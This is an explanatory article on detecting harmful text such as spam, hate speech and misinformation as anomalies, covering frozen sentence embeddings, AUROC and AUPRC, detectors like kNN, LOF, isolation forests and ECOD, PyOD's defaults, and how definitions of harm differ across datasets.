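# Harmful text as an anomaly: context-dependent labels and the limits of frozen sentence embeddings

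## What does it mean to treat harmful text as an anomaly?

Anomaly detection scores the items in a collection by how far they depart from data taken as normal. Banks use it to spot stolen credit cards, and engineers use it to spot failing machines. Researchers have also applied it to harmful text such as spam, abuse, hate speech and false news. It appeals here because a moderator on a large forum has millions of ordinary posts but perhaps only a few hundred harmful ones that somebody has read and labelled, and many of those may concern disputes from last year.

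There are two ways to build a filter from such an archive. A classifier trains on both the harmful and the harmless posts and fits a boundary between them. It needs many labelled harmful posts, and it works best on new harm that resembles the old. An anomaly detector can do without the smaller set of harmful posts. It models the ordinary posts, the *normal background*, and scores each new post by how poorly it matches them. Most of the method's difficulties arise because nothing in its training separates a hateful post from one that is merely odd, such as a recipe in Latin.

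### The task, and the vector it works on

*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for anomaly detection methods, defines the task as a function *f* that assigns each text a real number, with higher values for larger departures from normal patterns. The moderator then picks a threshold and reviews or removes any text that scores above it.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies in terms of probability. Let *p*⁺(*x*) be the probability density of normal data at the point *x*. An anomaly is any *x* for which *p*⁺(*x*) ≤ τ, for some small cut-off τ. A detector's scoring function can be −log *p*⁺(*x*), or anything else that rises as the density falls. Nobody knows *p*⁺ for forum posts, so every detector must estimate it from a sample, either directly or through a stand-in such as the distance to the nearest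 known posts.

Densities and distances can only be computed from numbers, so most current systems first convert each post into a *sentence embedding*, a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector) that a language model produces for a whole text. Ideally, texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A compact encoder such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 numbers per text. BERT, an older general-purpose language model, produces 768, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072. The embedding model is usually a *frozen encoder*, meaning that the builders don't train it further for the task. A general-purpose anomaly detector then scores the vector. This combination of encoder and detector is the *two-step method*.

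Researchers first tried detectors built specially for text. *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text* (Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2019) introduced CVDD, which learns a few typical themes from a corpus and measures how far a new text is from them. DATE (Manolache and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network on normal text to detect words that do not belong. Li and colleagues compared these with two-step methods, which embed the text and then run a general anomaly detector on the embeddings. Frozen OpenAI embeddings with a general detector performed best on six of eight datasets, and DATE performed best on the other two, both of which were spam datasets.

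### What the detector trains on

The normal background has to come from somewhere, and researchers have settled on three arrangements.

In *clean training*, the detector is fitted only to normal texts. Li and colleagues train on 70% of the normal texts and test on the remaining 30% together with all the anomalies. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, arguing that anomalies are hard to obtain. That is a fair reason not to train on harmful examples, but a weaker one for assuming that the training data contains none. Someone has to check the posts to know that, and a moderator with millions of posts has not done so. Ruff and colleagues say that training data consisting only of confidently labelled normal examples is rather rare in practice.

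*Contaminated training* drops the assumption. The detector fits unlabelled data that already contains some harmful texts, as a real archive would. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TAD-Bench*, another benchmark, work this way, with harmful texts at around 3% of each dataset. The detector is now estimating a mixture,

(1 − η) *P*⁺ + η *P*⁻,

where *P*⁺ is the distribution of normal texts, *P*⁻ that of harmful ones, and η the share of harmful texts in the training data. The larger η is, the more the harmful texts distort the boundary of the normal region. The arrangement of the harmful texts probably matters as well as their number. A thin scatter of unrelated insults may do little damage at 3%, but a few hundred copies of one scam make a dense patch, and a dense patch looks just like a normal topic. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised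 Anomaly Detection*, report that contamination severely degrades detectors. Their remedy is to clean the data first: they track how well a small network reproduces each item early in its training, and throw out the items that end up in sparse regions. Whether that would remove a patch of identical scams is less clear.

The remaining setup adds a few labelled anomalies to a large body of unlabelled text. Ruff and colleagues note that known anomalies can improve detection significantly, and *Anomaly Detection in Human Language via Meta-Learning* (2025) cites systematic studies in which methods using even a handful of them beat purely unsupervised methods on text. The task still differs from classification, because a classifier treats its labelled examples as representative of the harmful class, whereas here anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, including kinds that the labelled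 examples do not cover.

The term "semi-supervised" has more than one meaning in the literature. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), the survey that gave the field much of its vocabulary, uses it for training on normal examples only. Ruff and colleagues call that usage confusing and reserve the term for training with a few labelled anomalies.

### Two ways to grade a ranking

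A detector ranks texts, and two common metrics measure the quality of that ranking without fixing a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags.

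Two rankings can have the same AUROC but different AUPRCs. For example, six posts, two harmful (H) and four normal (N), could be ranked from most to least anomalous as H N N H N N or N H H N N N. Both rankings place the harmful post above the normal one in six of the eight possible pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. The AUPRC, calculated here by averaging the precision at each harmful post, is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75 for the first ranking. It is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.58, for the second, which has a false alarm at the top.

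McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the relation into a pair of formulas. Draw a harmful text at random and call its score *t*. Write FPR(*t*) for the share of normal texts that score above *t*, *F*(*t*) for the share of all texts that do, and π for the *base rate*, the share of all texts that are harmful. Then, averaging over harmful texts,

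AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(*t*) / *F*(*t*)].

Very few texts score near the top of the ranking, so *F*(*t*) is small there. Because the formula divides by *F*(*t*), errors in that range lower the AUPRC a lot. If the scores are random, normal texts pass any threshold as often as texts in general do, so the ratio is 1 and the AUPRC is π, which is the chance level. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore ten times chance when 3% of the texts are harmful, but worse than chance when half of them are.

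The chance level for AUPRC is the share of anomalies in the test set, which can differ from their share in the full dataset. In the SMS spam set of Li and colleagues, anomalies make up 3.3% of all messages but about 10% of the test set, because 70% of the normal messages go into training and all the anomalies go into the test.

Whether a moderator should rely on AUPRC depends on how the detector will be used. McDermott and colleagues show that having a rare class does not by itself make AUPRC the better measure, though a good deal of work has treated it that way since Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warned that ROC plots can mislead when one class is rare. AUPRC suits reviewers who can only read the top of the queue, because it gives more weight to errors there. But where two communities differ a lot in how much harmful text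 they produce, the same weighting means that choosing a detector by AUPRC tends to reward improvements in the community with more of it.

### The case for the framing

Barrett, Kingan and colleagues at Bloomberg (2022) argued most directly for treating harmful text as an anomaly in *A Lightweight yet Robust Approach to Textual Anomaly Detection*. They observed that the unwanted content in a large social media feed is rare and has no common theme, and so "better fits the definition of an anomaly than a class". Members of a class need to resemble one another, but one hateful post may be about immigration, another about a footballer, and a third may be a joke about a film. They share a relation to people rather than a topic. Hateful posts also change form over time and tend to be short, so a classifier trained on one collection may do badly on the next.

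Barrett and colleagues tested the methods on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, using other researchers' labels of which posts were hateful. Hateful posts made up 11% of the collection, and the team reduced that share to 1%, 2.5% and 5% to imitate a rare event. They then fitted two versions of a simple word-count model, which represents each post as a blend of topics and scores it by how much the topics fail to account for. The AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.70 at all three concentrations. DATE, the neural method, scored about 0.50, which is chance.

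This result is encouraging for the simple model but less so for treating harmful text as an anomaly. An AUROC of 0.70 means that a randomly chosen hateful post outranks a randomly chosen harmless one seven times in ten. On Reuters news stories, where the anomalies were articles about trade among articles about company earnings and takeovers, the same two models scored between 0.83 and 0.89. Barrett and colleagues define a textual anomaly in their experiments as a topical intrusion, meaning a text from one subject among texts from another, and the trade articles fit that definition far better than the hateful posts do. They also reported the best result from a sweep of settings, and choosing that setting requires labels our moderator would not have. They advise human review wherever the stakes are high.

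What counts as "normal" depends on the background text, which in the Stormfront experiment was the rest of a white supremacist forum. One line asking members to paste a given text under their YouTube videos is labelled "no hate", while an advert for a free e-book on a "Zionist-engineered" plot against Western civilisation is labelled "hate". A detector fitted to that forum measures how far a text departs from the forum's habits, so the same advert would stand out much more on a gardening site.

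An anomaly detector might also catch kinds of harm that nobody has labelled yet, a hope Barrett and colleagues touch on when they say that hate speech changes dynamically. Chandola and colleagues had already pointed out that new types of anomaly arise for which no labelled training data exists. Different kinds of anomaly also need not look alike, as *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) stresses, so labels for one kind may not help with another. For example, a detector might flag a new investment scam that a classifier trained on racial slurs would probably miss, if the scam reads differently from everything else on the forum.

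An anomaly detector might also react to the first posts about an earthquake. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, cats are the normal data, a dog is an anomaly in the strict sense, a rare breed of cat is an outlier, and a newly bred cat is a novelty. They still treat the three as one category, because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. On a forum, a scam, a post in Welsh and the earthquake posts can all get high anomaly scores, though only the scam is harmful.

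### Two assumptions

Treating harmful text as an anomaly assumes that it is rare and that it differs from normal text in the features the detector uses.

How rare harmful text must be depends on how the detector is trained. If the training data is contaminated with harmful text, that text must be rare, because the detector treats whatever is common as normal. Chandola and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods have high false alarm rates when anomalies are not far less frequent than normal items. If the training data has been cleaned well, the anomaly approach can still work when harmful text is common. Published figures are limited evidence that harmful text is rare. *Anomaly Detection in Human Language via Meta-Learning* reports that spam, fake news and hate speech often make up under 5% of the data, but most benchmarks are made by taking an ordinary classification dataset and discarding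 most of the harmful class. In the Stormfront dataset, 11% of the text was harmful before any was discarded.

The assumption about features is the more fragile one. The detector receives only the post's vector, and its score can be wrong for three reasons. First, the words themselves may not settle whether the post is harmful, in which case no encoder can help. Second, the words may settle it, but the encoder may blur the difference. Qian, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiFA* that embeddings built to capture meaning can obscure misspellings like "gr8t" and other surface oddities, and their method adds a separate count of characters and punctuation to recover them. Third, the vector may preserve the difference, but along with hundreds of others related to topic, length and tone, and a detector without labels cannot tell which of them matters.

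Chandola and colleagues noted in 2009 that malicious actors adapt to make their behaviour appear normal. This has become easier for people who post harmful text, because language models can now write fluent, unremarkable prose on request.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

How far the assumption about features holds depends a good deal on the kind of anomaly, and Chandola and colleagues supplied the standard division.

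A *point anomaly* is a single item that stands out against all the rest of the data. Cao and colleagues give a good example, a spam email for prescription drugs that begins "oxyccontttin no script needeeed". When they plotted the OpenAI embeddings of the whole dataset in two dimensions, this email lay at the edge, away from the main mass, so any smoothing the encoder does evidently has limits. The two-step method suits cases like this.

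A *contextual anomaly* is an item that is abnormal in one setting and normal in another. The remark "That's exactly what I'd expect from you" is a compliment under a post announcing a prize, but an insult as a reply to someone who has just admitted failing an exam for the third time. In the notation of Ruff and colleagues, the relevant density is conditional, *p*⁺(*x* | *t*), where *t* is the context, here the post being replied to. A detector that receives only the remark has to work with *p*⁺(*x*), which averages over every context. Both uses of the remark are the same string, so they get the same vector and the same score, and no threshold can separate them.

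"Contextual anomaly" has other meanings in work on text. In the CVDD paper by Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, the contexts are themes within a corpus, such as plot or sentiment in film reviews. Pantin and Marsala (2024), in *A Robust Autoencoder Ensemble-Based Approach for Anomaly Detection in Text*, use the term for a document from a neighbouring topic under the same parent heading. They also complain that research on text rarely distinguishes between kinds of anomaly and usually just inserts a document from one topic into another. A good score on "contextual anomalies" in such a paper is therefore no evidence that a method can detect insulting replies.

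A *collective anomaly* is a group of related items that is abnormal as a group, though each item may be normal on its own. Suppose four hundred accounts post "Lovely staff, would recommend this clinic to anyone" within an hour, with a word changed here and there. Each review looks normal by itself. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* describes a close parallel in networks of fake accounts, where each account can look as normal as a real one and only the unusually dense links between them reveal the group. A detector that scores each text's vector separately misses the review campaign, though a simple count of near-duplicates per hour would expose it. Contaminated training data can make matters worse, because the four hundred near-copies sit close together in the embedding space, so each has many near neighbours and looks more normal than an honest review.

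## How does a frozen sentence embedding become an anomaly score?

Suppose a forum member writes "You people ruin every thread". The two-step method turns this sentence into a single number that the moderator can compare with a threshold. The detector produces the number, but the encoder runs first and determines much of what the detector can find.

### From tokens to one vector

The encoder first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The compact encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 adds a marker at each end, so if each word here is one token, there are seven in total. It looks up a vector of 384 numbers for each token. Six layers then mix information between the tokens, so "thread" ends up with a different vector here than it would in a post about sewing. Hugging Face's specifications page for the model, *all MiniLM L6 v2*, lists a limit of 256 tokens, and the model drops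 everything after that. A scam link at the end of a long post may therefore have no effect on the score.

The detector needs one vector rather than seven, and the step that combines them is *pooling*. Xiao and Fan (2026), in *Text-ADBench*, compared three ways of doing it. Write *h*₁, …, *h*ₘ for the token vectors and *x* for the result:

- mean: *x* = (*h*₁ + … + *h*ₘ) / *m*
- last token: *x* = *h*ₘ
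- weighted mean: *x* = Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, where the weights add up to 1 and usually grow towards the end of the text

Using the last token makes most sense for models that process text from left to right, because only the final token's vector can draw on the whole message. The choice of method can change the results considerably. Xiao and Fan averaged the AUROC over all their two-step detectors. With one version of Llama 2, the average for SMS spam was 0.91 with the last token, 0.85 with the weighted mean and 0.79 with the plain mean. With a version of Llama 3, on Wikipedia entries where one category served as normal, the average was 0.95 with the plain mean and 0.75 with the last token. A moderator without labels has no obvious way to know which method will work best.

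all-MiniLM-L6-v2 uses the plain mean. This tends to weaken brief signals: a two-token insult in a post of 200 tokens supplies 1% of the average, although the layers will have spread some trace of it to the surrounding words. The model then rescales the pooled vector to length 1. For two vectors *u* and *v* of length 1,

‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2 − 2 cos(*u*, *v*),

so the distance between two texts depends only on the angle between their vectors. The cosine of that angle, or *cosine similarity*, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

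### Why topic tends to dominate

The encoder learned where to put each text from pairs of sentences that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Its makers used a billion of them, according to Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2 bf16 GGUF*. At each training step the model takes a batch of pairs (*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ), computes the cosine similarity of every *a* with every *b*, and pays a penalty when the true partner does not stand out. With *s* as a scaling constant, the penalty for one sentence is

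*L*ᵢ = −log [ exp(*s* cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(*s* cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ)) ].

Suppose *a*ᵢ is a question about how to restring a guitar. Most of the other answers in the batch will be about tax, football or the side effects of some medicine, so an encoder that recorded only the subject would usually pick the right one. Recording whether the answer is kind or contemptuous would seldom help and might even hurt, since a rude answer about guitar strings is still the answer to that question. This kind of training therefore does much less to separate texts by tone or stance than by subject, though it doesn't remove tone or stance from the vector.

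In *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022), the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, a larger relative of the MiniLM model, gave "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" a cosine similarity of 0.9. *TATA* (2023), a paper on stance detection, used the same encoder to match passages by topic, and counted any pair at 0.70 or above as sharing one. Its matched passages averaged about 0.80, so the two opposing claims were closer together than a typical pair of passages on the same topic. The 0.9 figure is probably at the high end, because it comes from a single pair of short phrases that share nearly all their words. Still, the Twitter study had to retrain an encoder on users whose stance was known before it could use the vectors to map beliefs, and a frozen encoder cannot be retrained.

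The nearest neighbours of "You people ruin every thread" are likely to be other posts about threads and how people behave in them, including a polite request to stay on topic.

### Distance to the neighbours

The last step is to score the vector. *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark for general anomaly detectors, distinguishes four types of anomaly by where they lie. A *global* anomaly is far from all the other data. A *local* anomaly is close to a normal group but differs from its immediate neighbours. *Clustered* anomalies form a group of their own, and a *dependency* anomaly has ordinary values in every dimension but an unusual combination of them.

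The simplest rule scores a text by how far its vector lies from the average of all the vectors. Wang (2024), in *EAD*, built a detector on this rule with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and tested it partly by planting passages from a newsgroup on Middle East politics among posts on computer graphics. The average works when the background has one subject, but a forum has dozens, and the average of posts about cookery and motorcycles may lie where there are no posts.

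The *k-nearest-neighbour* detector (kNN) avoids this by looking only at nearby texts. In the notation of Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *LUNAR*, the score is

kNN(*x*) = dist(*x*, *x*⁽ᵏ⁾),

where *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the *k*th closest text to *x* in the data that the detector fits. With *k* = 1 this is the distance to the single closest text.

A two-dimensional example shows which texts the rule flags. Four normal texts lie at the corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). An odd text lies at (4,4) and a harmful one at (0.5,0.5). In a separate, contaminated dataset, a spammer has added three near-copies of one message at (4,4), (4,4.1) and (4.1,4). A text in the dataset does not count as its own neighbour.

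| Text | Data the detector fits | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, any corner | four corners | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Harmful, (0.5,0.5) | four corners | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Lone odd text, (4,4) | four corners | 4.24 | 5.00 |
| Normal, any corner | corners and three copies | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Spam copy, (4,4) | corners and three copies | 0.10 | 4.24 |

The detector easily catches the lone odd text but misses the harmful one at any *k*. It scores the harmful text as more normal than the normal texts, because the harmful text lies in the middle of them. The harmful text is none of the four types of anomaly, so a different detector is unlikely to help. Wang's rule does worst, because the average of the four corners is (0.5,0.5) and the harmful text would get a score of zero. Cao and colleagues show a real case from a dataset of offensive tweets. When they plot the data in two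 dimensions, the OpenAI embedding of "#metoo are all racist!" lies well inside the mass of normal tweets.

Whether the detector catches the spam depends on *k*. With *k* = 1, each copy has another copy right beside it, so spam looks ten times more normal than normal text. With *k* = 3, there are too few copies, so the third neighbour is a legitimate text more than four units away. In general, each member of a group of *m* near-copies has *m* − 1 close neighbours, so the detector can only catch the group if *k* is at least *m*. For the four hundred clinic reviews, *k* would have to be at least 400, even if they were far from everything else. But then every legitimate subject with fewer than 400 posts starts to look anomalous too, and a busy forum may have hundreds of those. Somebody has to decide how large a group may be before it counts as normal, because that limit can't be determined from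 the data.

Clean training removes most of this problem because the detector then looks for neighbours only among normal texts, so the copies cannot make each other look normal. Many benchmarks use clean training, so their results are weak evidence of how a detector would handle a campaign already in the archive. Copies making each other look normal may also explain some of the published spam scores that fall below chance.

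### Comparing a text with its own neighbourhood

Plain distance works poorly as an anomaly score when texts on some subjects are more tightly packed than texts on others. In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues describe 502 points: a loose cluster of 400, a tight cluster of 100, and two strays, one of which lies just outside the tight cluster. If that stray is closer to its cluster than the loose points are to one another, no distance threshold can flag it without also flagging the loose cluster. On a forum, the loose cluster might be general chat and the tight one job adverts that all follow one template. A fake advert that departs slightly from the template would then be closer to its neighbours than most chat messages are to one another.

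Their *local outlier factor* (LOF) compares the density around a text with the density around its neighbours. It takes three steps, with *N*(*p*) for the *k* nearest neighbours of a text *p*, and *k*-dist(*o*) for the distance from a text *o* to its own *k*th neighbour:

reach(*p*, *o*) = max{ *k*-dist(*o*), *d*(*p*, *o*) }

density(*p*) = 1 / (average of reach(*p*, *o*) over *o* in *N*(*p*))

LOF(*p*) = average of density(*o*) / density(*p*) over *o* in *N*(*p*)

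The maximum in the first line smooths out chance differences between very close points. A text deep inside a cluster scores about 1, whether the cluster is tight or loose, and a text in a sparser spot than its neighbours scores higher.

In the plane, with *k* = 3, the corners score 1.00 and the lone text at (4,4) scores 3.36. The harmful text at (0.5,0.5) also scores 1.00, so LOF does not separate it from the corners. The spam copy at (4,4) scores 1.68, half the score of the same text on its own, because two of its three neighbours are as isolated as it is. With *k* = 2, its score falls to 1.17.

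Breunig and colleagues tested the effect of group size on a dataset with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. The members of the smallest cluster were strong outliers for *k* between 10 and 35. The cluster of 35 began to stand out only at *k* = 45, and the cluster of 500 never did. They advise computing LOF over a range of *k* and keeping the highest value for each point, with the top of the range set to the size of the largest group that should still count as outliers. If a message has at least *k* identical copies, the distances to its *k* nearest neighbours are all zero and its density is infinite. They suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions, which deals with copied and pasted spam but not with spam that has one word changed each time.

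LOF does not always outperform kNN. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* compared detectors on a large collection of datasets, twelve of which it classed as local.

On those twelve, the 2023 comparison reports, some of the methods based on local density outranked methods that had beaten them on the others. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) is closer to the case of harmful text because it built several types of anomalies from text and image embeddings. Every method it tested did much worse on local anomalies placed in the region of a normal class than on the other types. A hateful post about football among thousands of ordinary ones is probably a local anomaly of this kind at best.

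### Boundaries and random cuts

A *one-class support vector machine* (one-class SVM) draws a boundary around the normal texts instead of measuring the distance to particular neighbours. It maps the vectors into a space of many more dimensions and finds the plane that separates them from the origin by the widest margin. With the usual kernel, which measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

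score(*x*) = ρ − Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²).

The αᵢ are weights on the training texts, ρ is the offset of the plane, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Texts with positive scores lie outside the boundary. For the four corners with γ = 1, each weight is ¼ and ρ is 0.47. The corners score 0, the text at (4,4) scores 0.47, and the harmful text in the middle scores −0.14, which places it well inside the boundary.

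The method detects global anomalies well but cannot rank them, because similarity is practically zero for any text far away. A text at (40,40), for example, also scores 0.47. A parameter called ν limits the share of training texts that may fall outside the boundary. If a campaign contaminates 3% of the archive and ν is 1%, at least two thirds of the campaign must be classified as normal.

An *isolation forest* measures how easily random cuts can separate a text from the rest. Each tree picks a dimension at random, cuts it at a random value between the lowest and highest in the data, and repeats the process on both sides until every text is alone or the tree reaches its height limit. If *h*(*x*) is the number of cuts on the way to *x*, and *c*(*n*) the average number for a sample of *n* texts, the score is

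*s*(*x*) = 2^(−E[*h*(*x*)] / *c*(*n*)),

with the expectation E taken over the trees. Scores near 1 mean that a few cuts suffice. When the lone text at (4,4) is in the data with the four corners, the first cut isolates it three times in four, since three quarters of the range from 0 to 4 is empty. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that the method is effective at finding such geometrically isolated points within a sample.

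Training on clean data gives a different result. If the forest is trained on only the four corners, every cut falls between 0 and 1, so a new text at (4,4) always lands on the same side as (1,1) and gets the same score. Real training data includes some outlying points, which makes the problem less severe, but the score still doesn't reflect how far beyond them a new text lies.

Isolation forests have an advantage against campaigns because each tree is normally built from a small sample. If an archive of 100,000 posts contains 400 copies of a message, a sample of 256 posts includes about one copy on average, so the copies seldom make each other look normal. This only helps if the message is unusual, which the clinic reviews are not. Isolation forests are weaker on local anomalies. *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) also identifies a flaw in how they cut the data. Each cut uses a single dimension,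 so in two dimensions every cut is horizontal or vertical, which leaves artefacts in the scores. The extended version uses cuts with random slopes.

### One dimension at a time

Two fast methods go further and score each dimension separately. ECOD asks how extreme a text is in each of the 384 numbers. Let *F*ⱼ(*x*) be the share of texts whose *j*th number is at or below that of *x*, and *G*ⱼ(*x*) the share at or above it. As Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, define it, the detector computes

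left(*x*) = −Σⱼ log *F*ⱼ(*x*)

right(*x*) = −Σⱼ log *G*ⱼ(*x*)

and a third sum that uses, for each dimension, whichever tail is longer. The final score is the largest of the three. There is no *k* to choose and no other setting to tune.

With (4,4) added to the corners, one text in five is at least that far right and one in five is at least that high, so the text at (4,4) scores −2 log(1/5), or 3.22. No corner scores above 1.83. The text would also score 3.22 at (400,400), because the score depends only on its rank in each dimension. A campaign lowers the score quickly. Once the three copies are in the data, the one at (4,4) scores 1.69, below the 2.51 of the honest text at (0,0).

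HBOS, short for *histogram-based outlier score*, divides each dimension into bins and adds up log(1 / *height*ⱼ(*x*)) across dimensions, where *height*ⱼ(*x*) is the height of the bin that *x* falls into in dimension *j*. It can pick out a text in an empty stretch between two popular subjects, which ECOD would miss because the text is far from both tails. Unlike ECOD, HBOS requires someone to choose the bins.

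Adding up separate dimensions assumes that they are independent, so both methods miss dependency anomalies. For example, if one dimension tracked medical vocabulary and another tracked sales talk, a forum with a health board and a classified section would have plenty of posts high on either one. An advert for prescription drugs would be high on both, but neither method would detect the unusual combination. In real embeddings, there is little reason to expect any single dimension to track something a moderator cares about, because the training penalty depends only on angles and rotating the whole space would not change it. The independence assumption does not always prevent good results, however. ECOD on an OpenAI embedding had the highest AUROC, at 0.88, among the combinations that Cao and colleagues tried on SMS spam.

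### Detectors that learn

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses each vector through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *g*(*f*(*x*))‖², where *f* compresses the vector *x* and *g* rebuilds it. The narrow layer can retain only patterns that recur in the training data, so the network should rebuild the embeddings of ordinary texts well and those of unusual texts badly. It can catch dependency anomalies because an unusual combination of values breaks these patterns. It misses harmful texts that follow the same patterns as normal ones, and it may learn to rebuild a harmful campaign that appears often enough in contaminated training data.

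LUNAR, the method of Goodge and colleagues, feeds the distances between a text and its *k* nearest neighbours to a small neural network, whereas kNN uses only the distance to the *k*th. The network learns to output 0 for normal texts and 1 for artificial anomalies. Some of these anomalies are points scattered at random across the range of the data. On a toy dataset of four clusters, LUNAR fixed two faults in LOF. With a small *k*, LOF gave low anomaly scores to some empty regions far from any cluster, and with a large *k* it treated a whole small cluster as anomalous because the cluster had fewer than *k* points.

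LUNAR is still a neighbour method, though. The network receives the distances but not the vector, so two texts with the same list of distances get the same score, even if one is a threat and the other a recipe. The artificial anomalies don't help with this, because they train the network to recognise empty space rather than harm.

None of these detectors is best for every type of anomaly. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) notes that neighbour and density methods do well on local anomalies, while projection and variance methods are more reliable on clustered ones. A moderator who expects insults and spam campaigns has reason to use both kinds of method.

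### The off-the-shelf version

Most people who try the two-step method will probably not write any of this themselves. PyOD, a widely used Python library of anomaly detectors, packages it as EmbeddingOD, which joins any encoder to any of the library's detectors. PyOD's *Layer 1*, a short tutorial, pairs all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with kNN, and it is easy to take these for the defaults. PyOD's *Text and Image Detectors*, the reference page, shows otherwise. EmbeddingOD has no default encoder, so the user must name one, and the default detector is LUNAR. The MiniLM model is the default one level down, in the component that loads sentence encoders, as the code by Zhao, in *Source code for pyod.utils.encoders.sentence_transformer*, confirms. There are also three presets for text:

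| Preset | Encoder | Dimensions | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | MiniLM | 384 | kNN |
| balanced | mpnet | 768 | LUNAR |
| best | OpenAI large | 3,072 | LUNAR |

By default, the library's kNN detector uses *k* = 5 and Euclidean distance. In contaminated data, it can therefore detect an isolated group of up to five near-copies, but it misses a group of six because each member has five close neighbours. EmbeddingOD also rescales every dimension to the same spread before scoring. Distances then no longer follow cosine similarity exactly, and a dimension that barely varied before counts as much as any other.

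PyOD sets the threshold using a parameter called *contamination*, the share of training texts that the user expects to be anomalous. The default is 0.1, which places the top tenth of training scores above the threshold even when the training data is clean. In that case, the detector will flag roughly one ordinary post in ten.

The tutorial's own example shows how much these details matter. Its training data consists of four business headlines, each repeated forty times, and its test data has two new business headlines, plus one about a volcanic eruption and one about a signal from aliens. The yes-or-no labels would mark all four test headlines as anomalies, though the tutorial describes anomalies as texts that differ in topic or style, as the volcano and alien headlines do. Each training headline has 39 exact copies, so the distance to its fifth neighbour is zero, apart from rounding, and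 so is the threshold. Any headline that is not in the training data will score above that. The scores may well still rank the volcano headline above the one about the annual report.

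## Why do toxicity, spam and misinformation not share one definition of harm?

The volcano headline in PyOD's tutorial differs from the business headlines in topic, which the reader can tell from the words, but harm is often not in the words at all. The message "20% off all garden furniture until Sunday" is a newsletter if a shop sends it to customers who signed up for offers, but spam if the shop sends it to 100,000 strangers. The label depends on who asked for the message and how many copies were sent, and the text contains neither fact.

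Other kinds of harmful text depend on other facts:

| Kind | What makes the text harmful | Can a reader tell from the text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | It tends to drive people out of a discussion | Partly. An insult usually shows, but its effect on the people present does not |
| Hate speech | It attacks people for belonging to a protected group | Often, if it names the group. Coded terms hide the target, and somebody has to decide which groups count |
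| Spam | Nobody asked for it, and the sender sent it in bulk | No. Links and odd spellings are only hints |
| Misinformation | It is false on the evidence of the time | No. A sensational tone is only a hint |

The last row includes the words "of the time" because a claim's truth can change. "There is no vaccine against COVID-19" was true in the summer of 2020 and false a year later, but a frozen encoder gives it the same vector in both years.

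A detector can still do well because much spam contains recognizable cues, but no encoder can help when the text has none.

### One tweet under three definitions

Definitions differ even for abusive language, which depends most on wording. Jigsaw, a unit within Google, built the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022) gives the API's definition of toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make people leave. This definition concerns the comment's effect on its readers.

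In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. They count a tweet as hate speech if it expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members. They made offensive language a separate category because people also use slurs when they quote rap lyrics or talk among friends. By majority vote, coders labelled only 5% of the tweets as hate speech and 76% as offensive language.

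The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) has a broader category. In *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) labelled its tweets at three levels. Level A covers only whether a tweet is offensive. A tweet counts as offensive if it contains an insult or threat, open or veiled, or even a single swear word. The other two levels cover whether the offence has a target and who the target is.

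Zampieri and colleagues label one of their examples, "IM FREEEEE!!!! WORST EXPERIENCE OF MY FUCKING LIFE", as offensive with no target. It attacks no group, so it is not hate speech by Davidson's definition, though the coders in that study would probably have called it offensive because of the swearing. It is hard to see it as toxic by Jigsaw's wording, since few readers would leave a discussion because someone was celebrating the end of an awful experience.

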